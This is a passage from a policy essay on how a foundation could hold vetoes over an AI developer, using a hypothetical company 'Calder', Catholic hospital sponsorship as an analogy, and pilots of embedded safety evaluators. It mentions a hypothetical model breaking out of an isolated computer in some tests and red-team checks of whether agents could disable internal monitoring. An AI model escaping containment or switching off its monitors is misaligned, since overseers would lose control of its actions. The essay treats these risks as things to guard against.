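A Catholic sponsor answers to a bishop who knows the doctrine and can settle disputed cases, whereas an AI foundation answers to attorneys general with many other priorities and judges who may know little about AI. In 2025 Not For Private Gain also warned the attorneys general that their authority to protect OpenAI's mission reaches only the nonprofit's board, so they effectively lack any power the board lacks.

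However, an attorney general, unlike the bishop of Phoenix, can subpoena documents and ask a court to order changes, as California has done with OpenAI. Church oversight can also be hard for outsiders to check. Bouchard says a sponsor's reserved powers may include presenting regular reports to the Holy See, but SSM Health declined to give its annual reports to KFF Health News. OpenAI must make its reports on its mission public.

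That leaves nobody with the authority to decide what "safe" means. The founding documents can partly solve this by making the foundation's good-faith decision final, as Christ Hospital's agreement did for its board. Someone outside the foundation should then have the power to remove trustees who abuse that authority.

### A substitute for losing the Catholic name

A bishop can stop a hospital from calling itself Catholic, but no one controls an equivalent name for AI safety. That may not matter much, since losing the Catholic label changed little for the hospital in Phoenix.

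A foundation could create a substitute by owning the trademark on the company's main product and licensing it to the company. Customers would notice if the name disappeared, but revoking the license could ruin the company, so its managers might not believe the threat, just as HCA had little reason to fear that St. David's would dissolve their partnership. A duty to tell every customer within a day that the foundation has found a breach would be less frightening but more credible.

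### Money, speed and staff

Anthropic raised over 700 times as much in one share offering as HCA paid for Catholic Medical Center. Investors who supply that much money can demand weaker vetoes. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. However, Anthropic's offering set a record even though public investors can't choose a majority of its board. Some investors will evidently accept limits on their control, although it may have reassured them that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

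AI developers also work faster than hospitals. A hospital sale can wait two months for approval from Rome, but the same delay could make a developer lose its lead. Shorter delays seem survivable. OpenAI described one in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The company said it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on models it planned to release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But OpenAI chose this pause, and might have fought one that somebody else imposed.

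The risk that staff will leave is harder to address, and the foundation's best protection against it is to hold only narrow powers. Delaying one model is much less of a threat to employees' jobs and shares than dismissing a popular chief executive. OpenAI's committee has formally delayed two models without any known staff revolt.

### A schedule for an invented developer

Suppose the founders of Calder, an AI developer in Delaware, set up a foundation to protect its safety mission. The foundation holds one special-class share, which elects a majority of Calder's board and pays nothing. *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, also recommends separating a mission body's control from the company's profits. The foundation has eight technical staff of its own and enough money for two years, in an account that Calder can't access.

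Calder's certificate of incorporation requires the foundation's approval for five kinds of decision:

| Decision | Trigger | Information owed | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Starting a run that uses over half the computing of Calder's largest finished run, or restarting any run after an escape | Training plan, monitoring coverage, tests of the previous model | 14 days | No start |
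| Internal use | Giving staff a new model, giving any model new access to the internet or passwords, or switching off a monitor | Permissions, share of activity monitored, recent incidents | 5 days | New models run only on isolated computers; no other change |
| Release | Giving a new or updated model to anyone outside Calder, even as a preview | All test results, outside evaluators' full report, staff objections | 10 days; foundation may add 20 once | No release |
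| Safety policy | Changing the policy, making an exception or missing a review date | Old and new text, reasons, who asked for the change | 30 days | Old text stays |
| Sale | A merger, a sale of major assets, a transfer of a model's weights, or a contract that penalises Calder for obeying the foundation | Whole contract, side agreements, other offers | 60 days | No deal |

(A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

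The time limit starts when the foundation has all the information. The foundation has two days to list anything missing, so that it can't delay a decision by repeatedly asking for more. Calder can tighten its safety policy immediately, without approval.

If the foundation doesn't answer a request in time, the request is usually refused, because Calder can't take back a published model or undo a sale. The foundation can therefore block Calder by doing nothing, so its trustees need a rota of people who can decide at short notice. If they let requests expire through neglect, investors will have a good reason to demand the schedule's repeal.

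The remedies and the rules for amendment also differ:

| Decision | Remedy for a breach | How to amend the power |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Calder stops the run and locks away the model until the foundation reviews it | Foundation alone may lower the threshold; raising it needs the foundation and Calder's board |
| Internal use | Foundation can have access cut within an hour | Foundation and board agree, then publish the change within a week |
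| Release | Calder withdraws the model and tells customers why | Foundation and board agree after 60 days' public notice |
| Safety policy | Old text stays in force; after a missed review, no large run starts until Calder finishes it | Same as for release |
| Sale | Court order to stop or undo the deal | Two-thirds of trustees and the board agree, after 90 days' notice to the attorney general |

The foundation can refuse approval only if it determines in good faith that the decision creates a serious risk of catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI or theft of a model. This limit is meant to keep the trustees from overreaching. They couldn't block a model because they disliked its politics, for example.

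If Calder disputes a refusal, it can't go ahead until a court has decided. The certificate also names the foundation as a party that can sue and get an injunction, so the foundation shouldn't have to fight for that right the way the Methodists did in Texas. According to Fried and Reiter, Ben & Jerry's merger agreement gave the company, rather than its independent directors, the right to an injunction.

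Calder might have four large training runs, 12 changes to internal use, eight releases, ten policy changes and one major deal a year. That is 35 requests for approval, compared with 480 for the sponsor that approves every lease and loan in 20 hospitals. Eight people could examine 35 requests properly, but they would struggle if Calder began updating its models every week.

### A rival releases first

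One Monday a rival releases a powerful model. Calder's chief executive wants to release its own by Friday and estimates that each day of delay will cost $30 million. The foundation receives the file on Tuesday. On Wednesday its staff point out that the file is missing the result of a test of whether the model can break out of an isolated computer.

Finishing the test takes four days, and the foundation then has ten days to decide. Those 14 days would cost Calder $420 million. If the foundation used its 20-day extension as well, the cost would pass $1 billion.

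The chief executive proposes to call the release a preview and give it to 50 partners, but the trigger covers release to anyone outside Calder. A better argument for the release is that customers are moving to a rival with weaker safeguards, so a delay makes the world less safe. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that companies without guardians will rush to take up whatever business a guarded company abandons. The foundation can't dismiss this argument, but there will nearly always be a rival, so trustees who accept it before they see the test results would almost never use their veto.

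Suppose the model breaks out in three of 100 attempts. Calder's engineers say they can fix the weakness after release, and the foundation's staff disagree. The schedule gives the decision to the trustees, who must judge for themselves whether three is too many. They could approve a version that can't run programs, which Calder could sell while its engineers work on the fix. The trustees could still be wrong, because the test may have missed a worse problem.

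If Calder released the model anyway, the remedy would depend on how it was released. Calder can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, thousands of people may copy them before a judge reads the foundation's complaint. The founders could reduce this risk by requiring a release system that works only with a digital key from the foundation. Determined engineers might still bypass the key requirement, but they couldn't claim that they did so by accident.

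### An investor asks for fewer vetoes

A year later, Calder has enough money left to operate for nine months. A cloud-computing company offers it $20 billion if the foundation gives up its vetoes over training and internal use. The company argues that the foundation's veto over releases protects the public well enough.

The foundation can refuse, since nobody can amend either power without its consent. But Calder would still need money to pay its bills, and the chief executive says no other investor will commit in time. Catholic hospitals close to bankruptcy negotiate from much the same position.

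The foundation could offer faster reviews instead of giving up control. Cutting its review of training runs from 14 days to seven would save Calder up to 28 days a year over four runs. The cloud company would get much of what it claims to need, and the foundation would keep both vetoes. If the cloud company refused, the trustees would have reason to suspect that it had wanted control all along.

The cloud company might also get its way without changing the certificate. Suppose its contract charges Calder $5 million for every day that reserved computers stand idle. A 14-day review would then cost Calder $70 million, and people there would blame the foundation. The schedule covers contracts that penalise Calder for obeying the foundation, but the cloud company would reply that it charges all its customers for idle computers, and a court might well accept that argument.

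The worst outcome is that the foundation refuses, Calder runs out of money and the cloud company hires Calder's researchers, as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023. The foundation would still control Calder and could stop it from selling the weights, but the researchers would be using what they know to build models at a company with no such foundation. Calder's founders could make this less likely by raising money before they urgently need it, from investors who have read the schedule, but they couldn't rule it out.

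### Embedded evaluators

In both cases the foundation relies on information that comes mostly from Calder's managers. Outsiders working inside the company could check it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, including to the developer's systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat producers.

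Early trials found problems. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The pair could read OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen staff. They examined how much agent activity the monitors covered and whether agents could disable the monitoring, and wrote a 61-page internal report.

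Evaluators inside a company can also start earlier. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to give a mission body powers over training and internal use as well as release.

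In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access, but the pilot that OpenAI announced in November offers less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks at OpenAI. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions in the public report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about.

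Apollo has negotiated a longer stay at OpenAI, for six people over four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the pilot but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Safety researchers said much the same to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

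The restrictions on publishing matter less to a mission body than who sees the full report. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns with it directly. The committee could therefore learn about internal models from someone other than OpenAI's managers, and it has the power to act on what it learns.

The evaluators can't stop anything themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if it has little influence on a company's decisions. Calder's schedule gives their work influence by requiring their full report in every release file. If Calder denied them access to a system, they couldn't finish the report and Calder couldn't release the model. The foundation should choose and pay the evaluators, so that they don't depend on Calder for future work.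 It should also let them publish without Calder's approval. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would suit the powers over training and internal use, where five or 14 days is too short for a newcomer to understand the systems.

### Laws that enforce a published policy

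State and European laws can add penalties that a foundation can't impose. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it fails to follow its published safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

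A law that punishes a company for breaking its promises also gives it a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities, and it covers models used inside the company. The new framework lacks that commitment to stop and mostly covers models that outsiders use. California enforces the new, weaker framework and can penalise OpenAI for breaking it.

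A foundation could prevent this if its power over the safety policy covered every version the company publishes or files with a regulator. Calder's founders should add this wider power to the schedule, along with a rule that the filed version must contain every commitment in the internal one. The foundation would then control what Calder promises, and California could penalise Calder for breaking a promise even if the trustees never noticed the breach. The California law also applies to Calder's large rivals, but each can decide how much to promise.
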